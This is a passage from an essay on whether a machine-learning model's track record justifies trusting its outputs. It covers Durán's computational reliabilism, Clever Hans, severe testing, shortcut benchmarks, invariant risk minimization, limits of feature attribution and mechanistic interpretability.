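### A classifier of "criminal" faces

Durán's main example of misplaced confidence is a network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to classify faces as criminal or non-criminal. They used more than 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of them showing people with no convictions and the rest showing people who were wanted or convicted. Durán gives the network's accuracy as about 95%. (That figure is really an AUC of 0.954, not a share of correct answers.)

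Wu and Zhang also retrained the network with randomly assigned labels, and its accuracy fell to 48%. This was a sensible check for overfitting, and it suggests that the original network had found a real difference between the two sets of photographs. It does not show that the difference was in the faces, because if the two groups had been photographed under different lighting, random labels would have removed the link between lighting and label too. Wu and Zhang tried to account for lighting, angle and clothing, but this check could not confirm that they had succeeded.

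Durán thinks the mistake was relying on an incorrect indicator. All the evidence for the network was technical, and nobody had given it any concept of criminality, which depends on law, social conditions and psychology. He compares the network to Ptolemy's model of the planets, which predicted their positions well but was wrong about how they move. In a preprint of the same chapter, *Beyond transparency* (Durán 2025), he calls this kind of work "just a bunch of data analysis" and argues that good technical performance is necessary but not sufficient for justification.

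If the classifier kept its success rate on new photographs, a reliabilist who only counted successes would have to accept it. Durán can reject it mainly because his theory-based indicators also draw on what people know about crime, much as Sober relies on background theories to prefer "green" to "grue".

It is harder to see how the indicators would separate the two models at Hospital A. Suppose the same team built both, using the same films and the same medical advice. Most of the indicators would be identical, and the test score would favour the marker model. A lung specialist would reject a printed letter as a sign of disease if she knew the model used it, but Durán says that his theory does not depend on revealing an algorithm's inner workings. His technical indicators do include tests on data from other distributions, which could expose the marker. In that case, however, that one test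 would solve the problem, and other good practices, however many, would not make up for leaving it out.

*Challenges for Computational Reliabilism* (Alvarado 2024) raises a similar challenge, that features of the artefact itself may be indispensable to its reliability. Alvarado also asks how warrant gets from the indicators to the outputs, and what to do about opacity about errors. With a microscope, this transfer is fairly easy to explain, because the laws of optics that give us confidence in it also govern its lenses. A team's expertise has no such direct effect on which feature a network learns to use. Durán can reply that indicators come in degrees and give only provisional support, like most scientific evidence. That is reasonable, but it does not tell us how much support a given indicator provides.

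### What to conclude after an error

The difficulty of tracing errors is also a practical problem. The computer scientist Judea Pearl has complained that when deep learning fails, you cannot tell whether the fault is in the program, the method or a changed environment. In a 2025 defence of reliabilism, Durán links each kind of fault to a type of indicator and proposes a remedy for each way an indicator can fail.

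He first sets aside random faults, such as a one-off miscalculation. If the algorithm does not repeat the error when rerun under similar conditions, we can blame bad luck and still call the algorithm reliable. If the error recurs, it is probably systematic. This test is less informative for a trained network that always gives the same answer to the same image, because it will repeat every mistake it has learned.

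Sometimes an indicator that was adequate becomes inadequate when circumstances change. Durán's example is a face-recognition method that measures the eyes, nose, mouth and jaw, and fails when people start wearing masks during a pandemic. He calls the method conditionally reliable. We should suspend our trust in it while people wear masks, and we can restore that trust when the masks come off or a new method works on masked faces.

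For an incorrect indicator, he proposes an anti-defeat clause, under which people may keep relying on the indicator unless they have access to a better one that would make them stop believing the output. For the face classifier, theories of crime that exclude facial features would provide the better indicator.

When an indicator is missing, Durán turns to scientific debate, which he allows to override the other indicators. For example, a system called NarxCare wrongly flagged a patient as a drug misuser because her pets' prescriptions were listed under her name. No indicator covered this possibility, but doctors who checked her medical history could have found the explanation.

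These are sensible ways to respond to wrong outputs, but accidental success is a different problem. Durán says that an output that is accurate "even if by sheer luck" is by definition not an error. He has in mind a faulty calculation that happens to give the right answer once, which hardly affects the algorithm's reliability. But if nearly all of a system's right answers depend on a coincidence, there may be no serious error to prompt an inquiry. The marker model's 50 mistakes in 1,000 films look like ordinary misdiagnoses, and Durán's theory tolerates some of those.

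Conditional reliability comes closest to covering the marker model, since its success does depend on a condition. The difference is that people knew the face-recognition method measured noses and mouths, so they could predict that masks would cause trouble. At Hospital A, nobody knows that the room plan is what has to stay the same. Durán's preprint gives a real example of a condition that people discovered late. Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments, had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors. (The local doctors were not necessarily right, of course.)

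### Strange errors

*Learning to Live with Strange Error* (Rathkopf and Heinrichs 2023) develops Humphreys's objection. It defines a strange error as one that results from a change in the input that people would not notice or would consider irrelevant, and that anyone who knew the truth would find radically wrong. In a famous example, a network classified a slightly altered photograph of a panda as a gibbon with 99% probability. Strange errors can also occur with unaltered photographs.

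Rathkopf and Heinrichs imagine an oncologist who is right in 950 of 1,000 cases and a medical AI that is right in 990. The two disagree about whether a patient is eligible for chemotherapy. If only success rates matter, the AI's answer is better justified. If their errors are independent, they will disagree in about 59 of 1,000 cases, and the AI will be right in about 84% of those. Rathkopf and Heinrichs deny that these rates are enough to decide which answer is better justified. They argue that we can usually ignore the nature of other people's mistakes because we make similar ones ourselves, but we cannot assume that a machine's mistakes are like ours.

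A reliabilist could reply that we should count absurd answers separately. If the AI is right 99% of the time overall but only 30% of the time when its answer looks absurd to a doctor, then 30% is the relevant figure for an absurd answer. This still ties justification to success rates, though people must judge which answers are absurd. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) makes a related point against deferring to whichever of the doctor and the model is more reliable, because the comparison can give different results at different levels of detail, for instance over all patients and over patients of one kind.

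Humphreys suggested counting a model as reliable only if no input could produce an answer further from the truth than some agreed limit, with distance measured by people's judgements of similarity. Rathkopf and Heinrichs argue that no finite set of tests could prove that a model stays within the limit, and that the rule might make us reject an accurate model that occasionally gives strange answers in favour of a less accurate one that never does.

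An accidentally reliable system might never make a strange error. Rathkopf and Heinrichs doubt that a mistake can be radical when the only possible answers are that a disease is present or absent. When the marker model classifies a healthy patient as ill, the cause is medically irrelevant, but a tired doctor might have given the same answer, so the error is harder to notice than an absurd one would be.

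### Justifying a belief and justifying its use

Smart, James and colleagues (2020), in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, accept that a reliable model can justify a belief even if nobody can explain its output, but they argue that reliability is not enough to justify using the output to make decisions with serious moral consequences. One example is COMPAS, an algorithm that estimates how likely a prisoner is to reoffend. A prisoner cannot explain extenuating circumstances to the model, and the model cannot be held accountable for its score. Smart and colleagues think that people must be able to challenge such a decision and that particular people must be accountable for it. They recommend surrounding the model with human procedures, which they call a moral "wrapper".

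Computational reliabilists have a partial reply. According to *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), a reliable process gives people only defeasible reasons to use its outputs in deciding what to do, and the social indicators include practices that keep its reliability open to challenge, audit and correction. But a public debate about whether COMPAS is generally reliable does not give a prisoner a hearing about their own score. Something like the wrapper still seems necessary for that.

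Hearings can also reveal mistakes that a high success rate hides. The NarxCare patient, for example, could have explained whose drugs they were. But even if a risk score depended only on causes of reoffending, so its success was not accidental, someone would still have a moral duty to answer for keeping a person in prison because of it.

### When the record is enough

For many purposes, a good record is enough, even if the system has not captured the phenomenon. This is true when people want only predictions, when circumstances are stable and someone is watching for changes, and when mistakes do little harm or someone catches them.

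People rarely want only predictions. They usually act on them, which can change the outcome. Durán's preprint describes a network that correctly found that pneumonia patients with asthma were at low risk. These patients probably did well because hospitals gave them more intensive care. If a hospital used the prediction to send them home, they would lose the care that had made it true. The marker model has another limitation. Even if the room plan never changed, the model's output would mainly reflect what the doctors already suspected.

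Smart and colleagues recommend regularly checking whether a model still suits the people it serves, which can work well when a change is large. Suppose Hospital A checks 20 of the model's diagnoses a week with an independent test and stops using the model if it finds five or more errors. If the model is still 95% accurate, the hospital has about a 0.3% chance of a false alarm in any one week. If accuracy falls to 50%, it has a more than 99% chance of noticing in the first week. But if accuracy falls only to 90%, the chance of noticing in any one week is about 4%. Even when the check detects a drop, some patients will already have had the wrong diagnosis.

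How much this matters depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Someone who uses a background-dependent model to find gulls in holiday photographs loses almost nothing when it mislabels a warbler. The engineers of Ariane 5 could not accept even one failure, so thirty successful flights with another rocket would have been poor reassurance.

### Checking answers one by one

If someone can check each answer separately, the process that produced it need not be reliable. We can confirm that 633 is not prime by multiplying 3 by 211, even if the suggestion came from the victim of the cosmic rays. The newsletter Understanding AI described another example in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed.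 Alpöge had found it with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof would be just as correct if Claude had produced a thousand failed ones first.

Durán and Formanek call a justification surveyable if it is finite and the person concerned can check it in a finite time. Reading this proof's 17 million lines at one per second would take about 590 eight-hour days, so in practice nobody could survey it unaided. People rely on the checking program instead, and they have to confirm that the formal statement it checked is the Riemann hypothesis. The program still has to be reliable, but it applies fixed rules of logic, and its reliability does not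 depend on how Claude found the proof.

Outside mathematics, checks are usually slower and less conclusive. In 2020 researchers using a search system called BenevolentAI identified baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for Covid-19. Durán says in his preprint that if such a system had no scientific knowledge built into it, researchers should not believe its suggestion until they had assessed it against what they knew about the disease and tested it in clinical trials. Such checks are practical for one promising drug but may not be for thousands of X-rays, because the model would save doctors little work if they had to confirm every answer with another test.

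A hospital might compromise by checking only the patients the model classifies as ill. At Hospital B, where the marker is unrelated to the disease, the marker model would classify 500 of 1,000 patients as ill. Follow-up tests could identify the 250 of them who were healthy, but nobody would test the 250 ill patients without the marker.

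## Tests in which the phenomenon and the correlate come apart

Checking every answer separately takes a lot of work, but a few well-chosen cases can be enough to find out which feature a system uses. The best-known example involves a horse.

### Clever Hans

In 1904 a horse in Berlin called Hans was famous for answering questions by tapping his hoof. His owner and trainer, Wilhelm von Osten, believed that the horse could read, count and do arithmetic. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst considered whether Hans was instead responding to something about the questioner. Both explanations fitted most of Hans's performances, because the questioner usually knew the answer.

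In *Clever Hans*, Pfungst describes how he separated the phenomenon from the correlate by making sure that nobody present knew the answer. To test reading, someone showed Hans a number card that only Hans could see. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could know both. If Hans could read and add, the questioner's ignorance should have made no difference.

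| Task | Right when the questioner did not know | Right when the questioner knew |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number card | 8% of 49 | 98% of 42 |
| Finding a written word | 0 of 12 | 14 of 14 |
| Adding two numbers | 3 of 31 | 29 of 31 |

Hans clearly needed a questioner who knew the answer, but these results do not show what he got from that person. Von Osten thought that Hans could hear a question even if the questioner only thought it. He had tested this, for instance by putting ear-muffs on the horse. Hans was wrong in 19 of the 20 tests in which von Osten believed he had blocked the sound, and right in all 28 in which he believed he had not. These figures look as good as Pfungst's, but von Osten knew what result to expect and could influence the horse without realising it. When Pfungst repeated the tests, Hans was sometimes right with the sound supposedly blocked, and he did just as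 well when Pfungst did not think the question at all.

Pfungst then used large blinders to hide the questioner. Hans was right in only 2 of 35 tests when he could not see the questioner, and in 89% of 56 tests when he could. He wore the blinders in both sets of tests, so discomfort does not explain the difference. An earlier pair had been too small. Hans strained to see around them, and in 39 of 108 tests Pfungst could not tell whether he had glimpsed the questioner. Hans got 72% of those 39 right. Von Osten counted them as tests in which Hans could not see the questioner, which would have put his success rate in such tests at about 53%.

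Pfungst found the signal by watching von Osten closely. Questioners leaned forward slightly after asking, which started the tapping, and jerked their heads up very slightly when Hans reached the right number. Pfungst then gave the signal on purpose. He asked Hans to add 3 and 4 but did not move until the fourteenth tap, and Hans tapped 14. About 25 more tests of this kind had similar results. These results are stronger evidence than the failures alone because they show that the suspected signal was enough to produce an answer, right or wrong.

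### Severe tests

In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), the philosopher Deborah Mayo argues that passing a test supports a claim only if the claim would probably have failed the test had it been false. Hans's public performances were not a severe test of his arithmetic, because he would have given the same answers without knowing any arithmetic, as long as the questioner knew the answers.

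Suppose Hospital A claims that its model relies on the lesion, and tests the claim on 20 films with a pass mark of 15. At Hospital A, a model that relied on the lesion would pass 98.9% of the time, and one that relied on the marker would pass 99.97% of the time. At Hospital B, where the marker is unrelated to the disease, the first model's pass rate would be the same, but the second's would fall to about 2%. The 20-film test is therefore a severe test of the claim at Hospital B, but does not test it at Hospital A.

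This reasoning resembles the earlier calculation with deciding cases, but it does not require an initial probability for the claim. It must, however, account for the different ways the claim could be false. The test at Hospital B is severe against the possibility that the model relies on the marker. But a model that relied on the patient's posture would probably pass if ill patients had the same posture at both hospitals.

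### Changing one feature

An intervention changes one feature and holds the others fixed. If someone paints the lesion out of an X-ray but leaves the marker, a model that relies on the lesion should change its answer, while one that relies on the marker should not. DeGrave and colleagues used this method when they swapped the laterality markers on X-rays. A model may also respond to traces of the edit, such as a blurred patch, so it helps to make a similar edit elsewhere in the image for comparison.

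In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) chose 40 medical exam questions from the New England Journal of Medicine, each with a short text and a picture, whose answers depended closely on the picture. They kept the text but replaced each picture with one that matched a wrong option, which made that option the right answer. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 52%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 81% to 48%.

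Gu and colleagues conclude that many models rely on learned pairings of pictures and answers, and do not interpret what the picture shows. That may be part of the explanation, but the scores show that the pictures also affected the answers. A model that ignored the new pictures would have repeated its old answers, and so could have been right only on questions it had previously got wrong. For GPT-5, those were about 17% of the total. It got 52% right, so it must often have changed its answer to match the new picture. Some of the new pictures may also have been harder to interpret, as the researchers acknowledge.

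*Medical-Checklist* (2026) proposes a test in which each medical image has two captions, one correct and one in which a random medical term replaces the right one. A model that compares the captions with the image should choose the correct one, while a model that ignores the image should do no better than 50%. However, a random replacement could produce a caption that makes no medical sense, such as "a fracture of the left ventricle", which a model could reject without using the image. Running the same test without images would show how often this happens.

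### Removing an input

Gu and colleagues also removed the pictures. On the full set of New England Journal questions, GPT-5 scored 81% with pictures and 68% without. On questions from another medical journal, JAMA, it scored 87% with pictures and 83% without. Many of these questions describe the patient, so a good doctor might also answer them correctly without the picture.

The result is more surprising for 175 questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer from the text alone. Each had five options, so guessing would score 20%. GPT-5 scored 66% with the pictures and 38% without them. An older model, GPT-4o, scored 3% without the pictures because it usually refused to answer, which was arguably the best response.

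To find out how GPT-5 did better than guessing, the researchers replaced the wrong options with answers from other questions. When they replaced all four, its score without pictures fell to 20%, so the original wrong options must have provided most of the clues. Its score with pictures rose to 91%, probably because the new wrong options were easy to rule out.

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models on six sets of questions about images and videos. Without the images, the models kept an average of 70% to 80% of their original accuracy. This ratio can exaggerate the problem, because guessing earns some points. A model that scored 70% on yes-or-no questions with images and 50% without them would keep 71% of its accuracy, even though random guessing would also score about 50%.

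Another of their results does not depend on this ratio. Asadi and colleagues trained a small language model, which could not process images, on the text of a large collection of questions about chest X-rays. On new questions from the same collection, it scored higher than all the leading models and more than 10% higher than radiologists on average. These questions are therefore not a severe test of whether a model can read an X-ray.

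Still, a model that can answer without the image may still use the image when it has one, just as a doctor who suspects pneumonia from a cough and a fever may look at the X-ray. A test that asks a model to guess without the image may also underestimate how much it can do from the text. GPT-5.1 did worse when told that the image was missing and asked to guess than when it got the same question with no mention of the missing image.

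If accuracy does fall to the level of guessing, the model needs the image, but the test doesn't show which part. Both of Hospital A's models would fail on blank films. Blacking out only the lungs would be more informative, because the marker model would still be right 95% of the time. *A critic evaluation of methods for COVID-19 automatic detection from X-ray images* (Maguolo and Nanni, 2020) reports a similar test on Covid films. Networks trained on films with the centre blacked out got results similar to those from whole films. The edges therefore contained enough information to separate the two groups, but the test doesn't show that networks trained on whole films had used it.

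### Using cases where the correlation breaks

Edited films may not resemble any that a hospital would produce. Real films from a place like Hospital B avoid this problem, but two hospitals usually differ in several ways at once. If a model does badly at the second hospital, the cause could be a different X-ray machine or a different way of labelling patients.

Comparing two groups of films within Hospital B can help distinguish these explanations. The marker and the lesion indicate the same answer on half of the films, and a marker model would be right on 90% of those but only 10% of the other half. An unfamiliar machine would be more likely to lower accuracy in both groups.

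Researchers can also write cases in which a correlation does not hold. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen tested language models that had been trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In the training data, the second sentence usually followed from the first if all its words also appeared there. The researchers wrote pairs for which this was not true, such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor". BERT was right more than 80% of the time on the standard test, but less than a fifth of the time on pairs like this. Random answers would have scored about 50%, so a score this low is good evidence that BERT relied on shared words.

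### Rewording the question

Some tests make a change that should not affect the answer. Gu and colleagues reordered the options in the 175 questions that required a picture. Without pictures, GPT-5's score fell by ten questions, from 38% to 32%. With pictures, it rose by eight, from 66% to 71%. The researchers take the fall as a sign that the model relied on the order of the options, but say the rise may be random. Since the changes are similar in size, chance could explain much of the fall too, although other models' scores without pictures also fell.

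*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four closely related versions. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when a group counted only if the model was consistently right across repeated tries and all four versions. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of all the models' wrong answers.

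Random errors alone would cause part of this fall. If a model makes such errors and is right 97% of the time, it will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. Random errors do not suggest a shortcut. A model that always got one version of a question right and another wrong would be more suspicious, and repeating each version several times can distinguish the two patterns.

The 86% is also not a success rate for easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept the first question they wrote in each group only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries. They ran those trials in May and June 2026. Leading models made significant progress on the test over the six months before its release in November, according to Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*.

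Passing a rewording test is weak evidence that a system has captured the phenomenon if the rewording leaves the correlate in place. Similarly, if Hospital A made every film slightly brighter or rotated it by two degrees, the marker model would still give the same answers.

### Planets and forces

The tests so far change a system's inputs but require the same kind of answer. Another test gives the system a new task that should be easy if it has captured the phenomenon in the stronger sense. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) does this with planetary orbits. Johannes Kepler described the orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton later explained them by a force between the sun and the planet that is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses and *r* is the distance between them.

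The researchers simulated 10 million sequences of planetary positions using Newton's laws. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next position. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, and its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that repeats the planet's last position.

They then trained the network a little further to predict forces. If it had been calculating orbits from masses, positions and velocities, a few examples should have been enough, because a simple formula gives the force from these quantities. But after training on the true forces at 1% of the points on our solar system's orbits, it predicted the forces at the other points poorly.

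In a larger experiment, the researchers trained the network on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated solar systems. They then used a program that searches for formulas to fit one to the network's predictions in each of five samples. This produced five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which does not include the distance. As a check, they gave a simple comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, and the same procedure recovered Newton's law in all five samples.

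This comparison is not entirely fair, because the network was given only positions. In these simulations, a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path, so the orbit contains little information about that mass. In the larger experiment, Vafa and colleagues gave the network two true force values from each system to help. The test on our solar system largely avoids the problem, because they rescaled the forces for each planet so that its mass no longer mattered. The network did badly there too, so the missing masses cannot fully explain its poor results.

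They also tested networks trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. When they trained one further to reconstruct the board, it put some pieces in the wrong place, but the legal moves on the reconstructed board were often the same as on the real one. The network often seemed to have learned just enough about the board to predict legal moves.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the orbit network had failed. That network had divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate symbols, so at the start of training it had no information about which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues gave their own network ordinary numbers instead and added noise during training to make it more stable. When the network could use 100 earlier positions, its internal activity closely matched the dimensions of the planet's ellipse, but when it could use only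 the last two, the activity matched the force almost perfectly. The network with the longer history made better predictions, so choosing by accuracy would have favoured Kepler's method over Newton's.

A network that fits ellipses has still captured planetary motion in the weaker sense, because its answers depend on where the planet has been. It would do well in any solar system where one sun controls each planet's path. Adding a large third body would distinguish it from a network that had learned Newton's law, because the planet would still obey that law but would no longer follow an ellipse.

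A transfer test also requires researchers to say in advance what the system should have learned. Vafa and colleagues could show that the network had not learned Newton's theory, but they could not determine from this exactly what it had learned.

### Features that stay the same across environments

In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) tried to use differences between populations during training. Their method takes data from several environments, such as different hospitals or years, and looks for features for which the same prediction rule is best in all of them.

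The model has two parts. The first, Φ, turns an input into features, and the second, *w*, turns those features into a prediction. If *R*ₑ is the model's error in environment *e*, training minimises

*R*₁(*w* ∘ Φ) + *R*₂(*w* ∘ Φ) + …

on the condition that, with the same Φ, no other *w* would have a lower error in any of the environments.

Suppose the marker at Hospital A matched the disease in 95% of films one year and 91% the next, while the lesion matched it in 90% both years. Half the patients were ill each year. The marker would match in 93% of the pooled films, so ordinary training would still favour it. But a patient whose film had the marker would have a 95% chance of being ill in the first year and a 91% chance in the second, so no single probability is best for both years. A patient with the lesion would have a 90% chance in both. The new method would therefore produce a model that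 relies on the lesion and ignores the marker. That model would score 90% at Hospital A instead of 93%, but also 90% at Hospital B, where the ordinary model would score 50%.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested a new training method on coloured pictures of handwritten digits. The colour matched the label in 90% of one training set and 80% of the other, but in only 10% of the test set. They also mislabelled a quarter of the pictures, so a model that used only the digit's shape could score at most about 75%. A network with ordinary training scored 17% on the test set, and one trained with the new method scored 67%.

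*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) later found that, in a simple linear case, invariant risk minimization may choose the wrong features unless there are more environments than unstable features. An X-ray could easily have thousands of unstable features, and few hospitals can collect data from that many environments. For more complex models, the paper showed that the method can fail badly unless the new data resemble the training data, in which case ordinary training may work just as well.

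Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), two of the researchers who had proposed the method, compared it with others on seven datasets in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. None of the special methods, including their own, clearly beat careful ordinary training. The choice of data may partly explain this result. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that many such tests leave the harmful correlates in place. Grote and colleagues write that techniques from game theory and causal inference for predicting how distributions will shift "are proven to work only under stylized conditions".

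The method can also reject a genuine sign of disease. Suppose half the patients at one clinic are ill but only 10% at another, and the presence or absence of a lesion on the film matches the patient's condition 90% of the time at both. A patient whose film shows a lesion then has a 90% chance of being ill at the first clinic but only a 50% chance at the second, because most patients there are healthy and some of their films seem to show a lesion. The lesion fails the test for a stable feature even though the disease causes lesions in the same way at both clinics.

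### Correlates that nobody suspects

Many of these tests seem to require that someone already suspects the correlate. Before Pfungst found the signal, a man called Schillings had tried to disturb Hans with various movements. They had no effect because they were the wrong movements, but Schillings concluded that Hans did not depend on visual signals.

Pfungst did not have to guess the signal to run his first tests. He kept the questioner ignorant of the answer, which removed every signal that depended on the questioner's knowledge, whether a nod, a breath or a tone of voice. He changed the number on the card and checked whether Hans's answer changed with it. Hospital A could similarly paint lesions into randomly chosen films. If the model's answers did not change, the staff would know that it was relying on something else, even if nobody had thought of the marker.

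This approach works only if nothing else reveals the change. When Pfungst asked Hans on which weekday certain dates fell, Hans got 4 of 14 right, although the questioner did not know the answers. But the horse's keeper was present and knew those four answers. Similarly, an unnatural edge could reveal that a lesion was painted. The people painting it also need to know what a real lesion looks like.

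Random assignment can separate a phenomenon from many unsuspected correlates at once. Sending patients to Hospital A's X-ray rooms at random would separate illness from the marker and from anything else that differs between the rooms, such as the brightness of the films or the habits of the technicians. The proportion of patients who are ill would still differ between rooms by chance, typically by about 3 percentage points with 500 patients in each of two rooms, and by about 16 with 20 in each. Random assignment to rooms would not help with correlates unrelated to the rooms. For instance, the sickest patients might still have their X-rays taken lying down.

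Researchers cannot randomly assign a disease to patients, so they often have to test a model at varied hospitals instead. Suppose a correlate has a 30% chance of failing to track the disease at each new hospital, independently of the others. The chance that it fails at one or more hospitals is then about 83% with five hospitals and about 97% with ten. But hospitals are not independent, because doctors learn similar methods and buy similar machines, so a model that detects collapsed lungs by the chest tubes used to treat them could pass at hundreds of hospitals.

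## Evidence from inside the system

A model that looks for chest tubes might pass every test of its answers, but anyone with a copy of it can also examine how it calculates them. The weights of a trained network are numbers in a file, and a program can record every intermediate result for a given X-ray. But there may be billions of these numbers, and none has a label such as "tube". Researchers have developed several ways to interpret them.

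### Which parts of the film moved the score

Feature attribution gives each part of an input a number for how far it raised or lowered the model's output. Hospital A's two-feature model has weights of 2.94 for the marker and 2.20 for the lesion, and its average score over the hospital's films is zero. A film with a marker but no lesion scores 2.94 − 2.20 = 0.74. The attribution is +2.94 for the marker and −2.20 for the missing lesion, so the marker determined the model's answer.

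When a network takes in pixels, a program can calculate an attribution for each one and colour the film accordingly, producing a heat map. If the map highlights the corner of a film, the network may be using the marker there, or it may be responding to the corner's brightness or the film's edge. A map that highlights the lungs is no more conclusive, because a chest tube would be there too. A highlighted region therefore gives the staff a hypothesis, which they can test by editing the film and checking whether the answer changes.

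### Shortcuts that nobody suspected

Heat maps would be most valuable if they could reveal a shortcut before anyone had thought of it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether they can. They planted shortcuts in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs by adding a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of a single class. In the hand X-rays, for instance, they put the tag on the films of children who had not reached puberty.

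They then checked that the networks had learned the shortcut by adding the tag to images that each network had assigned to other classes. To pass, a network had to switch more than 85% of these images to the tagged class. The normal networks they used for comparison switched fewer than 10%.

The researchers tried three types of explanation: heat maps, made by four methods; concept scores, which measure how much an answer depends on a concept the user names; and rankings of the training images that most influenced an answer. When the researchers knew about the tag and looked at images that contained it, the heat maps usually highlighted it. The blurred background was hard to detect even for someone who knew about it.

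But the maps also tended to highlight the tag when the network ignored it. The researchers compared each map with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. For the dog photographs, the simplest method scored 0.71 with networks that relied on the tag and 0.76 with normal ones. Some of this similarity may come from blank areas that the maps share. Still, a user who saw the tag highlighted could hardly have told whether the network relied on it.

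The researchers also compared the two kinds of network on images without the tag, to imitate a user who does not know about it. For the hand X-rays, three of the four methods gave similarities of 0.35 to 0.39, which are weak by the paper's own scale. The maps did differ, so this result seems less damaging than the paper suggests. However, a user with only one network has no normal one to compare it with, and even if she had one, the difference would not point her to the tag.

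In a final experiment, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model. Some received a warning about possible shortcuts. The median ratings were as follows.

| Explanation shown | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
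| Concept scores | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Among people who were not warned, those who saw an explanation were slightly more doubtful about the shortcut model than those who saw none, but they did not reject it. The only group that rejected it had both a warning and concept scores. Someone has to think of the tag before it can be given a concept score.

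*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this conclusion. It proposes a way to compare all types of explanation when the shortcut is unknown, and argues that some may be effective. Both papers could be right, because a program might measure a difference between explanations that is too subtle for a user to notice.

### What an attribution cannot guarantee

A more general problem is that many attribution methods compare a film with an average film, whereas users often want to know what a small change to this film would do. Suppose a model's score depends only on the brightness of a film's border. If the average score is 20% and a film with a brightness of 6 scores 60%, the attribution for brightness is +40 points. It would be the same whether the score was rising, falling or flat around 6. A film that scores exactly 20% gets an attribution of zero, even if making its border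 slightly brighter would raise the score steeply.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem affects every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions for an input add up to the difference between the model's score for that input and the model's average score. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate contributions from its features, each feature gets the attribution it would have had on its own. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two of the most widely used methods, have both properties.

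Suppose a user looks at such an attribution and decides whether the model's output depends on small changes to a feature. Let the sensitivity be her lowest probability of detecting this dependence in any model that has it, and the specificity her lowest probability of correctly finding no dependence in any model without it. (This is a different sense of "sensitivity" from Nozick's.) If the models can be as varied as neural networks are, then

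sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

whatever rule she uses to interpret the attribution. Tossing a coin also gives a total of 1, so the attribution guarantees her no improvement over guessing.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and SHAP and Integrated Gradients might do better on real networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, and found that both methods were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the input, sometimes did much better on tables of data such as credit records. No method did well on images, but the researchers treated each pixel as a separate feature. A hospital's marker covers many pixels, so this result is weaker evidence about highlighted regions.

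They recommend asking a precise question and running the model many times to answer it. For example, a user might want to know whether a 5% change in the ten pixels of a watermark can change the output by more than 1%. If the output cannot jump too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would detect such an effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. This test intervenes on the input and needs no attribution.

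*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that attribution can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features. A rough example is a model that outputs 1, for illness, when a film has both a marker and a lesion, and 0 otherwise. Removing either feature changes the output from 1 to 0, so each has an effect of 1, but a complete method must give the two features attributions that total 1. *Sum-of-Parts* recommends giving a single number to the whole group.

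### A network that adds on a circle

Researchers can sometimes go further and work out a network's whole method. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) did this in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* for a small transformer that adds two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and gives the remainder after division by 113. For instance, 100 and 20 give 7. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

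The model soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the others, because it had memorised the training answers. After about 10,000 rounds of training, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Its score on the training pairs was perfect both before and after this change, even though it now reached those answers by a different method.

When Nanda and colleagues examined the network, they found that its internal activity rose and fell in regular waves as the inputs changed. They worked out that it was using this algorithm:

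1. It turns each number *a* into an angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 for some whole number *k*, and represents the angle by its sine and cosine.
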